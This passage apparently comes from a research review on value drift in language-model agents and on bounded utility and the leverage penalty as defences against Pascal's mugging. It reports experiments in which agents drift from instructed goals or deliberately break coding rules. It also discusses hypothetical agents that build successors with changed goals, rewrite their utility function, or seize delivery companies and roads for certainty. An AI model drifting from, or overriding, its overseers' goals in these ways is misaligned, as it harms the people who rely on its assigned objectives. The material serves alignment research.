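Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times with the values fixed, and ten more times with the agent free to rewrite them and pass the revision on to the next session. The final programs earned these average scores on test cases the agent had not seen:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may revise values |
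|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Revision cut the gap between the highest and lowest averages from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall in openness and the rise in conservation were statistically significant. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

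A shrinking gap suggests that something pulls different starting values closer together, perhaps the demands of the task or the model's own habits. Random copying errors would tend to push agents apart, and a constant bias would shift them all by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. This inference goes beyond what Liang and colleagues claim. It also rests on scores, and two agents with quite different values could write equally good programs. The experiment did not test whether the revised values still served the original ones, so its results don't show how much of the change was drift.

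In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether such a change could be undone. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. On five tasks, a second model rated the agent's decisive style at 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

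The memories recorded what users wanted, so the agent may have kept its brisk style partly because it had learned something about its users, which would not count as drift. A follow-up with 240 responses from two other models measured how far the answers moved in meaning. After the description was restored, the answers were on average still 78% as far from the originals as before in one model, and 80% in the other. But the memories in this pilot were 50 general technical questions and answers, written in advance. The edited description did not influence their content, so they are unlikely to have preserved its character. Tallam accepts that any change to the context might have produced the result, since no condition both restored the description and cleared the memories.

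Some papers on drift over longer periods contain no measurements of real agents. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) projects a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, based on 847 simulated workflows. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent could distort its memories by repeatedly summarising them, and offer a framework for preventing this.

### Changed behaviour and changed goals

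An agent that buys the wrong stocks may have a new goal, or it may have misread its instructions, copied its past actions or lacked the skill to do better. Arike and colleagues measured behaviour and made no claim about what went on inside the models, but they also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run. In the hardest setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini had apparently lost track of its goal, although the context that distorted its trades could have distorted its answer too.

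Menon and colleagues found that after a takeover, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but had trouble following it. After a change of goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it looks more like poor execution than a new goal.

Saebo and colleagues came closest to separating deliberate violations from mistakes. They checked the code for forbidden patterns and used a second model to look for signs that the agent had planned to break the rule. When GPT-5 mini abandoned efficiency for security, both measures reached 100% by the ninth task, so the violations were intentional. When the instructions favoured convenience and there were no comments opposing them, the pattern check found violations that the second model did not confirm,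 which suggests they were mistakes. But even a deliberate violation need not involve new values. GPT-5 mini may have favoured security from the start and followed the contrary instruction only until the comments outweighed it.

BioBlue does not resolve this question either. The models' early success suggests that they understood the task, but Pihlakas and colleagues leave open whether the later failures reflect limited ability or a problem with the models' objectives.

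None of these experiments changed the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The drift came from text in the context, the memory or the instruction file, and a fresh copy given the original text would presumably start with the original tendencies. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a lasting change in the goals a model acquires in training. But for an agent that runs for months on its own notes, a drifted goal in those notes could matter just as much as such a change.

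### Stakes, probabilities and the formal models

No agent in these experiments faced a tiny chance of a vast payoff. The trading agents made ordinary trade-offs between profit and emissions, and the BioBlue agents collected modest rewards at each step. The most severe code comment was a warning of major fines, with no probability given, and the main results do not separate mild comments from severe ones. Menon and colleagues also ran a small emergency-room test, in which the agent had to put insured patients first but was pressured through messages to favour the sickest. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, far too high a probability for Pascal's mugging.

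Agents can therefore drift without being offered a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, as in Pascal's mugging. A defence aimed only at such gambles would not address drift caused by imitation, unclear instructions or conflicts with trained values. The experiments do not rule out that enormous stakes could also cause drift, because none of them varied the size and probability of a payoff.

These results also provide little evidence about Theorem 7, in which an agent chooses its own future policy and accepts a distant loss because discounting makes it look small. The agents that rewrote their value statements did something similar, since their choices guided later sessions. But nobody measured how far each choice fell short of the best one, or how much weight the agents gave to the future.

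The simpler models of drift fit these results better. Agents that behave well, fail at an unpredictable step and rarely recover resemble the model with a small risk of drift at every step. In the trading results, though, longer profit phases led to more drift, which suggests that the risk is not constant. The takeovers resemble the copying model, in which a successor inherits its predecessor's error. But unlike the successors in that model, GPT-5.1 could still read the original instructions, and it returned to them.

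## Bounded utility

Bounded utility puts a ceiling on how much any promise can be worth to the agent.

### How a ceiling stops the mugger

Suppose an agent cares about happy days, and the utility of having N of them is

U = 1 − exp(−N/N0)

Here exp(−x) means e to the power −x, where e is about 2.718, and N0 is a constant that sets how quickly the curve flattens. N0 days are worth 0.63, twice as many are worth 0.86, and three times as many are worth 0.95. More days are always better, but their value never reaches 1.

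An offer that comes true with probability p can therefore add at most p to the agent's expected utility. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering, and valued the wallet at one happy day. If N0 is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, one day is worth about 1/10,000. The mugger's offer is worth at most 1/(10 quadrillion), a trillion times less, so Pascal keeps the wallet however much the mugger promises. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay, argues that anyone can extract money in the same way from an agent that gives in to such muggings.

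A bound on utility prevents the mugging only if the ceiling is low enough. One day is worth about 1/N0. If N0 were 10^17 days, the wallet would be worth less than a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a vast reward, so Pascal would hand it over. The agent refuses every such offer only if p, the probability of the reward, is smaller than 1/N0. Even with N0 at 10,000 days, the agent would give up a day for a one-in-a-thousand chance of living for a million years.

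### Gambles with infinite expected value

The main argument for a ceiling on utility comes from the St Petersburg gamble. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) uses a version in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. The gamble creates 2 happy lives if the first flip lands heads, 4 if the first heads comes on the second flip, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. An agent that values every life equally should therefore prefer the gamble to saving any finite number of lives for certain, even though the gamble always produces a finite number.

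With the exponential function and N0 at 1,000 lives, the same coin is worth about as much as 10 lives for certain.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how strange the unbounded answer is by adding a second, independent coin. However many lives the first coin produces, the agent would trade them for the gamble on the second coin, which hasn't been flipped yet. But the two gambles were identical before the first coin was flipped, so the agent can't conclude that the second was better.

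They also prove that the trouble does not depend on expected utility. Suppose that for any certain payoff and any probability, however small, some larger payoff at that probability is better. Then for any payoff x0, there is a payoff x1 such that a ½ chance of x1 is better than x0 for certain, an x2 such that a ¼ chance of x2 is better than x1 for certain, and so on. These payoffs can be combined into one gamble with a ½ chance of x1, a ¼ chance of x2, a ⅛ chance of x3, and so on. The gamble is at least as good as its ¼ chance of x2 alone, which is better than x1 for certain. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes.

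Mennen, in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, uses a similar argument against utility that is linear in lives, meaning that *n* lives are always worth *n* times as much as one. Let M be the mugger's enormous number. There might be M copies of the agent, and a genuine mugger who will kill nearly all of them if one copy refuses to pay, which favours paying. It is much more likely that M copies exist and every mugger is a fraud. A policy of paying would then waste an enormous amount of money, which favours refusing. But there might also be M² copies, M of whom meet genuine muggers, which favours paying again. The possibility that there are M² copies and every mugger is a fraud then favours refusing again.

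The recommendation depends on where the list of hypotheses stops, just as the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … depends on where the adding stops. Mennen therefore holds that linear utility gives no coherent preferences in this case, and rejects the view that people who value lives linearly should pay the mugger.

Instead of bounding utility, one could change the probabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* was comfortable with unbounded utility as long as extremely good and bad events were sufficiently unlikely. The expected-value sums can then converge, but de Blanc proved that priors based on the length of computer programs do not make such events unlikely enough.

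### Whether every life counts equally

The main argument against a ceiling is that it makes some lives count for less. Barrett argues that if happy lives are valuable, each one must add as much moral value as the last, since any other rule would be arbitrary. With the exponential function, a person born when N is already 5N0 adds less than 1% as much utility as the first person, though life matters equally to both.

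Suffering makes the problem worse. The original mugger threatened to kill people, so an agent's utility needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. Suppose the agent scores D deaths as −(1 − exp(−D/D0)), with D0 at one million. Ten million certain deaths score −0.99995, while a 99.9% chance of everyone on Earth dying scores −0.999, so the agent prefers the second. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of extreme risk-seeking especially implausible.

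One response is to separate value from utility. Each life could have the same value, while utility, the number the agent uses to choose between gambles, levels off because the agent dislikes risk. Barrett leaves open whether this answers the charge of arbitrariness or only moves the problem elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas add that a leading theory of risk, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, does not allow this response. In that theory, an attitude to risk changes the weight of a probability, so a chance p of payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the agent's risk function and u its utility function. However cautious the agent is, this product can grow without limit unless u is bounded above.

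Mennen questions the intuition behind equal counting, that events far away can't affect what is good here. People sometimes act on the wishes of dead friends, who are distant in time. If Alice and Bob are both in danger and only one can be saved, Mennen sees a reason to save Bob if a copy of Alice is already safe on her way to another planet, because Bob would otherwise lose his only life. These examples show that distant facts can sometimes matter, but not that the value of ordinary, distinct people levels off as their number grows.

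Utility could also treat experiences equally and still be bounded if it were linear in a weight that totaled 1 across all the experiences in the universe. An agent that put its own weight at 10^−100 would know that no mugger could control more than 10^100 times as much. Mennen is not convinced, because there is no strong reason to believe that such a weighting exists in nature. If people had to invent one, they would care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another.

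### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Bounded and unbounded utility both have strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas prove that some strangeness is unavoidable, using a story about a person with one year left to live. The devil offers to swap that year for a 99.9% chance of 10 years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

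A theory can respond in three ways. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes allows an agent to refuse an increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in its probability. A *non-transitive* theory can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first.

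Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory is not timid, there is always a payoff large enough to make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite series of slight drops can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble in the series must then be better than the original certain payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

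For an agent that maximises expected utility, being timid about a good is the same as having a ceiling on its utility. With the exponential function and N0 at 100 years, the agent takes the devil's first three deals, which bring it to 1,000 years at 99.7%, but refuses the fourth, which offers 10,000 years at 99.6%. In general, once the payoff exceeds about 6.9N0, it has more than 99.9% of the maximum utility, so the agent won't accept a 0.1% cut in probability for any larger payoff, even an infinite one.

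Refusing to risk 1,000 years of life may seem sensible, but timidity is harder to defend in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. A second option increases the happy life to 10^80 years and adds one second to the misery. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper bound, a bounded agent rejects the second option, even though the chance of winning is one half.

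They also construct a series of apparent improvements that a timid agent must refuse at some point. The first option is a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The second is a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of a consolation prize of saving 999. Each step after that multiplies the main prize by ten and lowers the consolation prize by one life. After 1,000 steps the consolation prize is zero, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. A theory that is timid about this trade has to deny that the last option is better than the first.

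Defenders of bounded utility accept this conclusion. They reply that refusing seems absurd here because nobody thinks value is almost exhausted after 1,000 lives. If the series started with a large enough number, a bounded agent would refuse a step for the same reason it eventually refuses the devil's deals. That makes the position consistent, but someone who finds the later deals attractive has no new reason to accept it.

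Barrett also rejects recklessness but thinks ceilings are the wrong way to avoid it, because they also affect choices with ordinary probabilities. In one example, an agent can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 90% chance of creating 10^27 lives. An agent with a ceiling might choose the first option, which Barrett considers clearly wrong. With the exponential function, this happens only if N0 is below about 434 lives, an oddly low figure for an agent concerned with humanity. The example shows that some ceilings lead to bad choices at ordinary probabilities, but a higher ceiling would avoid the bad choice in this case.

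### Drift below the ceiling

Bounding an agent's utility does not prevent value drift, since the bounded agent in Theorem 7 can still lose everything. Tětek and colleagues note that their model also covers agents whose possible value per step grows over time, as long as time discounting outpaces the growth. The fixed limit on each step therefore does not cause the drift.

In the formula for the largest loss, min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)), only the second term comes from the ceiling. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the first term alone would allow a loss of about 35,000 at step 1,500. The ceiling reduces this to 100, but that is all the value the agent could still earn.

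A ceiling on utility limits the damage only as measured by the agent's original goal. Suppose that designers value every life equally and give their agent the exponential function only to protect it from muggers. A future with 7N0 lives has a utility of 0.9991, and a future with 1,000 times as many lives has a utility less than 0.001 higher. If the agent settles for the first future, it loses almost nothing by its own measure, but its designers lose 99.9% of the value they could have had.

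### When further gains are smaller than the error

The flat part of the curve can also cause a failure that an agent with linear utility would not have. The following argument is an inference from the exponential function and the definition of an ε-optimizer, not a published result.

When the agent has N units of what it values, the most it can still gain is 1 − U, which equals exp(−N/N0). This is smaller than ε once

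N > N0 × ln(1/ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.001, that point is about 6.9N0. It is the same number as in the devil's deals because the calculation is the same: beyond it, no improvement is worth 0.001.

Past this point, an ε-optimizer can do anything that preserves its existing total and still be within ε of the best choice. It might carry on as before, stop, or build a successor with a different goal. Stopping is not value drift, since the agent can neglect its goal without the goal changing. Building the successor would be drift if nobody intended the change, and the agent would have no reason to reject that option. An exact optimizer would never reach this point, because the curve keeps rising and so more is always better.

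Greater accuracy postpones the problem, but not by much. The shape of the curve matters more, as a comparison with the function N/(N + N0) shows:

| Agent's error ε | Saturation point for 1 − exp(−N/N0) | Saturation point for N/(N + N0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 N0 | 99 N0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 N0 | 999 N0 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 N0 | about 1,000,000 N0 |

Both functions have a ceiling of 1 and value the first unit at about 1/N0, so they protect a new agent from the mugger about equally well. The second approaches its ceiling much more slowly, so it gives the agent a reason to continue for far longer. But every bounded function eventually saturates for an agent with a fixed error ε, because the remaining gains must fall below ε.

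The harm from saturation depends on what N counts. If it counts the people an agent has ever cured of a disease, nothing the agent does later can reduce the total. Once it has cured 7N0 people, it gives up less than 0.001 of utility by abandoning medicine. If N instead counts the people who are healthy at the end of the agent's work, and they need continuing care, abandoning them would reduce utility from 0.999 to about 0. That loss is roughly a thousand times the agent's error, so an agent that gives it full weight will keep caring for them.

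Even then, the ceiling protects only part of the population. If 100N0 healthy people depended on the agent, it could let the number of healthy people fall by 93%, to 7N0, and lose less than 0.001 in utility. Time discounting could remove the remaining protection, since even a complete collapse would count for less than ε if it happened far enough in the future.

All of this assumes the agent's error has a fixed size. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − exp(−N/N0) to exactly 1 once N passes about 37N0, but it can store exp(−N/N0), the remaining distance to the ceiling, accurately until N is about 700N0. An agent that compared outcomes by this distance, with an error proportional to it, could keep telling better outcomes from worse ones well beyond 6.9N0. This would help with rounding errors, but not much with errors from a poor model of the world, which need not shrink as the agent nears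 the ceiling.

### Sacrifices near the ceiling

Even an exact optimiser behaves oddly when its utility is near the upper bound. Suppose N counts the people alive, N0 is one billion, and a civilisation of 20 billion people faces a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. The only way to prevent it is to sacrifice half the population. Losing 10 billion people would reduce utility by about 0.000045. The disaster would reduce it by almost 1, which is an expected loss of about 0.0001, so the agent makes the sacrifice. An agent with linear utility would refuse, because the sacrifice would kill 10 billion people to avoid an expected loss of two million.

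Raising N0 prevents this. With N0 at 10 trillion, utility is almost linear across a population of 20 billion, and the agent refuses the sacrifice. It also refuses to give up one life for Pascal's one-in-10-quadrillion chance. But raising N0 makes the agent more vulnerable to muggers who are slightly more believable. It would now give up that life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough number of others, which an agent with N0 at one billion would not do.

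### Value that already exists elsewhere

If utility has a ceiling, the value of helping someone can depend on how many people already live well in places the agent will never reach. In Barrett's example, the agent is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 happy lives, with a 1 in 10^18 chance that it contains only one. The first option adds 10^60 lives if the world is big, and the second adds one life if the world is small. If N0 is 100 million, utility in the big world is already so close to the ceiling that the first option adds at most about 10^−44 to expected utility. The second adds about 10^−26, so the agent chooses it, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If N0 is 10 billion, the agent chooses the first option.

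Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar choice in a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations covered up a terrible past. An agent with bounded utility might prefer an action that helps a few people only if there was a cover-up to one that helps everyone alive only if there wasn't.

Supporters of timidity see nothing wrong with this. They think it is reasonable to create good things where value is not already close to its maximum, even if the agent can create far fewer of them there. That seems defensible for goods such as art or knowledge, where a new example may add little to a large collection. It is less convincing for the relief of suffering, since a person in pain is no better off because many people far away are happy.

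The exponential function avoids part of the problem. If the agent knows that B lives exist elsewhere, every gain it could make shrinks by the same factor, exp(−B/N0), so its ranking of the options stays the same. In Barrett's example, the ranking changes because the two options pay off in worlds with different amounts of existing value.

Equal shrinkage still matters to an agent that makes errors. If the agent learned that 7N0 happy lives existed in another galaxy, every gain it could make at home would fall below 0.001. With ε at 0.001, it might then stop helping anyone. This extends the saturation argument to value that the agent did not create. Learning about the galaxy would not change the agent's goal, but it would leave the agent with almost no reason to pursue or preserve it. Applying the ceiling only to the difference the agent makes would avoid this, though Beckstead and Thomas note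 that philosophers have objected to evaluating choices that way.

### Spending without limit to be certain

Bounding an agent's utility doesn't limit the effort it puts into reaching the maximum. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if 100 parcels arrive and 0 otherwise. After sending them, it is 99% sure that they will arrive. Tracking the vans might raise this to 99.9%, and buying the delivery company might raise it further. If its goal doesn't penalise such measures, an exact optimiser will prefer any that makes it even slightly more certain, and it may eventually take control of the roads.

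Such an agent could still be safer than one with unbounded utility. An agent that wanted as many parcels as possible might try to seize every factory on Earth with only a 1% chance of success, because it would value success so highly. The agent that wants only 100, and is already 99.9999% sure of getting them, would reject a plan to seize the factories if the plan had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and losing the parcels. It would still be dangerous if drastic measures could increase its certainty without putting the parcels at risk.

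Approximation error affects this agent differently from one with an unfinished task. With ε at 0.001, the agent can stop checking once its doubt falls below one in a thousand, because no further measure can gain more than that. But it doesn't have to stop, because buying the delivery company is also within ε of the best choice, unless the goal includes a penalty for it.

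## The leverage penalty

The leverage penalty limits how strongly an agent believes a vast promise, whereas a ceiling on utility limits how much the agent cares about it. The more people a stranger says the agent can affect, the lower the probability the agent gives the claim before seeing any evidence.

### Why great influence is improbable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the reasoning behind the penalty, and Yudkowsky (2013) developed it in *Pascal's Muggle*. If N people exist and one of them decides the fate of all the rest, someone picked at random has a 1/N chance of being that person. Several people can share responsibility for an outcome, but if "solely responsible" means that the chain of causes runs through at most ten people's decisions, at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. If each person's fate also depends on at most ten such events, a random person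 has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fate of N people. The same limit holds for a randomly chosen point in any finite network of causes and effects, so the argument doesn't depend on counting people.

The philosopher William MacAskill reasons similarly about history. As *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* summarises his argument, people should start out doubting that they live at the most influential time, because they should reason as if they were a random sample of observers. *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* states the rule that in a population of n people, the prior chance of being among the m who rank highest on any property is m/n. This makes it unlikely that the population is huge and the person reasoning is also near the top of it, but it doesn't make a huge population unlikely in itself.

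Suppose a mugger promises to save N lives, and the agent's prior probability that he is honest is 1/N. The expected number of lives saved is then N × 1/N = 1, however large N is. Suppose the agent then sees evidence that is L times as likely if the mugger is honest as if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises to about L/N, as long as L/N is still small, and the expected number of lives saved becomes about L. The mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number, because only the strength of the evidence affects the result.

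### Why complexity matters too

One expected life for five dollars would still be an excellent bargain, so an agent with only this penalty might pay. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the agent instead offers a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives, which is again worth one expected life.

The expected-value sum also fails to converge. If there is a 1/N chance of saving N lives for every large N, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long, and which lets the agent affect N people, has a prior of about

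(1/2^k) × (1/N)

Multiplying the penalized probability by N lives leaves an expected value of 1/2^k lives. If the mugger's story takes 40 bits, his offer is worth about a trillionth of an expected life, and the agent keeps its five dollars. In the standard version of the complexity penalty, the 1/2^k weights add up to no more than 1 across all programs, so the expected-value sum converges.

This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem that unbounded utility makes the sum diverge. The proof assumes that probabilities fall no faster than some computable function. Dividing by N breaks that assumption, because short programs can specify numbers that outgrow every computable function. But for the same reason, no program could calculate the penalty exactly for every hypothesis.

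The cancellation depends on what the agent counts. A mugger might offer one person a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary one. A penalty based on the number of people affected would not reduce the probability of this offer. Counting points in the causal network would help only if such a moment required a similarly vast number of physical events.

### Influence over 10^80 units of life

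The penalty might seem to forbid anyone from believing that humanity's choices matter for the distant future. *Pascal’s Muggle* works through this case. The galaxies that humans could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and Yudkowsky uses the same number as a very rough figure for the centuries of life they could support. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. If their decisions settle the fate of all that life, with up to ten decisions bearing on each fate, the prior probability of being in their position is about

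10 × 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^−68

About 226 bits of evidence can overcome this penalty, since each bit doubles the odds and 2^226 is about 10^68. A person who flips a coin 226 times and writes down the results ends up sure that a particular sequence occurred, even though it was just as improbable beforehand.

Everyday experience can supply this much evidence. If there will be 10^80 centuries of life, and only 10^11 of them contain experiences like those of humans on Earth, then having such experiences is evidence of about 10^69 to 1 that you are one of those humans. Someone who also believes they are one of only 10,000 people making a major contribution to humanity's survival needs only 23 more bits of evidence, because most of the improbability comes from being an early human at all.

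The calculation assumes that experience can be taken at face value. If simulations of Earth outnumbered the original by 10^20 to 1, a person's expected influence would fall from 10^80 units of life to 10^60, which is still a lot. Yudkowsky argues that the penalty alone is no reason to believe in such simulations when the stakes are only 10^80.

### When no evidence is enough

The penalty causes more trouble when the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), so overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky generously estimates that everything a human brain takes in over a century could favour a hypothesis by at most 10^(10^26) to 1, which is far too little.

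In the story, the mugger tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard, ready to save a googolplex of people. The agent accepts that the mugger has astonishing powers but remains certain that he won't save that many. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

The same reasoning could interfere with science. A physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that future people could use dark energy for computing, and so create a googolplex of people. Anyone alive now could help or hinder that future, which would give them enormous influence, so a colleague who applies a leverage penalty rejects the equations. The physicist suggests that the effects of her actions may cancel out exactly. The colleague replies that so few people have ever lived that each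 must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence, and that a ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still far too much influence to be plausible.

Hanson's argument makes the combination of three claims improbable: that the equations are true, that a googolplex of people will exist because of them, and that the colleague is one of the few who can decide whether those people exist. The colleague therefore doesn't have to give up the physics. An agent could accept the equations and doubt its own position instead, perhaps by suspecting that it is in a simulation, but it would still be certain, whatever it saw, that it did not have this influence.

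### Paying a mugger without believing him

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the agent can respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose that morning the agent thought the chance of seeing a hole in the sky was less than one in a billion. Seeing one multiplies the probability of the mugger's claim by at least a billion, so if he promised to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, the expected number saved rises to at least a billion. The agent pays, even though it still thinks the chance that he is honest is only about a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3.

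Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspicious, and Mennen gives a good reason to agree in *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (2017). Suppose the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, some other surprising claim is also true, and a third party offers generous odds on that claim. Most people who had watched the sky open would give the mugger's tip some weight. An agent with the leverage penalty would ignore it because it depends on the mugger's honesty. The agent would therefore give him five dollars to save lives but refuse to bet five dollars on his tip.

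Yudkowsky preferred to pay and also reconsider the prior. An agent that put the odds against a claim at a quadrillion to one, and then saw billion-to-one evidence for it, would ordinarily lower those odds to a million to one. Yudkowsky would instead suspect that the first estimate was wrong, since a well-calibrated agent should hardly ever see such evidence.

Why doesn't the agent revise its prior as soon as it imagines the scene? If it sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that the sky will open, and would then give the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance, consistency requires it to give him at least one chance in 10^15 already. Yudkowsky accepts the inconsistency as a result of limited computing power, much as a person may not know what follows from a set of axioms until someone points out the key step. Mennen replies that anyone who has thought the scene through has already done the computation. This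 seems right, so an agent that plans to revise its prior has no good reason to wait.

Mennen also suspects that Yudkowsky's discomfort has a different source. An agent that values each life equally should pay five dollars to save a billion lives in expectation, however small the probability of saving anyone. An agent that would refuse every payoff, no matter how large, at a low enough probability has a bounded utility function, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

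### Refusing as a policy

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Yudkowsky in 2017, defended refusing at first and paying once the sky opens, but for a different reason. He argued that an agent that pays for a mere story encourages people to tell such stories, just as robbers would carry bananas if people handed over money to anyone who pointed one. A mugger who can tear open the sky could easily get five dollars by other means, so he has little reason to lie for it.

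This policy makes sense if the agent cares mainly about not being exploited. But an agent that values lives equally and gives the mugger's claim any ordinary small probability would accept a great deal of exploitation for a chance to save 3↑↑↑3 people. Mowshowitz answered that the choice also affects what similar agents do in other worlds, including the ones the mugger claims to control. That makes the stakes of refusing large too, but doesn't show that they are larger.

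Mennen also argued, by comparing policies, that the penalty is not a correct reason for an ideal agent to refuse. The argument again involves N copies of an agent, one of which meets a genuine mugger who will kill the others if it refuses. The copies share a policy, so the agent can ask which policy works best without assuming that it is the chosen copy. The calculation therefore no longer includes its chance of being that copy, which was the source of the 1/N.

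A commenter on *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* pointed out that frauds would approach the copies too. Suppose there are N copies, the genuine case has a probability of 10^−30, and otherwise frauds approach one copy in ten billion. A policy of paying then saves about 10^−30 × N expected lives and costs about 5 × 10^−10 × N dollars. N cancels, so each expected life saved costs about 5 × 10^20 dollars, and the agent should refuse. Mennen conceded the point. Comparing worlds of the same size therefore has the same effect as the leverage penalty, without any special prior.

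But in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen showed that the answer keeps changing as the agent considers larger and larger populations. The follow-up also traces the penalty to an assumption about sampling. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were picked at random from the people in whichever world exists. Under the self-indication assumption, it also gives each world extra weight in proportion to the number of people in it.

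Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or two exist, and everyone can bet on the result. A winning bet on two people pays out twice, once to each person. An agent that counts everyone's winnings equally should therefore bet on two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, as the self-indication assumption recommends. But the leverage penalty comes from the self-sampling assumption. If such an agent uses self-indication and the number of people it expects to exist is infinite, the chance that the mugger is honest becomes one infinite number divided by another. A prior that made huge populations improbable enough would avoid this, but Hanson's argument provides no reason to adopt one.

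### What the penalty leaves unchanged

The leverage penalty changes an agent's beliefs about what is at stake. It doesn't make the agent better at choosing, so it doesn't remove the kind of error that can grow through self-modification. The limit in Theorem 7 depends only on ε, γ and the number of steps, so an agent with the penalty could still lose everything.

The penalty does make the theorem easier to apply. Being within ε of the best available value means nothing if the expected values don't converge. The penalty makes them converge, so the agent's distance from the best value is well defined.

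If the penalised beliefs are wrong, that is a belief error. Tětek and colleagues prove that the limit on losses from such errors doesn't grow when a perfect optimiser modifies itself. The agent judges each possible successor by its current beliefs, so it has no reason to build one that doubts the penalty.

Even if the loss doesn't grow, the agent can still lose all the available value. The theorem uses the agent's largest prediction error after any possible history, however rare. If the sky had opened and the correct chance of seeing the mugger keep his promise were now 50%, but the agent still put it near zero, the error would be about 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the theorem then allows a total loss. This is a worst-case limit, and an agent that never saw such evidence might lose nothing.

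The penalty could help an agent keep its goal by removing one reason to change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Another agent claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real could make the AI give in, so it might change its utility function to become immune to such threats.

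That change would be deliberate, so it would not be value drift, but an agent that rewrites its goal imperfectly might change more than it intended. A leverage penalty that applied to paperclips as well as people would make the threat too improbable to matter, so the AI would have less reason to change its goal. This benefit is an inference from combining the two ideas.

### Small errors in the penalty itself

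The leverage penalty balances one enormous number against another, so it is sensitive to small errors. The following calculation is inferred from the form of the penalty and the copying model of drift.

Suppose the prior is 1/N^a, where *a* should be exactly 1, and a successor copies *a* as 0.9999. Multiplying the prior by N then leaves N^0.0001 instead of 1. If N is 10^80, N^0.0001 is about 1.02, so the expected value is only 2% too high. If N is a googolplex, N^0.0001 is 10^(10^96), and the mugger wins again. An error in the other direction would make the agent ignore a googolplex of lives even after seeing evidence that should have made it pay. A bounded agent is much less sensitive to such errors, since changing N0 by 0.01% in the exponential function changes the utility of any outcome by at most about 0.01%.

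An ε-optimizer might accept the faulty copy. The copy behaves almost normally until someone names a large enough number, and then it might give away everything. If the original agent thinks the chance of this is below 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is below 0.01 out of 100, which is within the error the agent tolerates.

Designers could avoid the problem by having the agent cancel N algebraically before calculating anything. The value of a vast offer would then depend only on the evidence and the complexity of the story, and the agent would have no exponent to miscopy.

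### Leverage over successors

An early version of an agent may shape the goals of every later version, so the leverage penalty might apply to the belief that protecting those goals matters. This extension of Hanson's argument to self-modifying agents is also an inference, not a published result.

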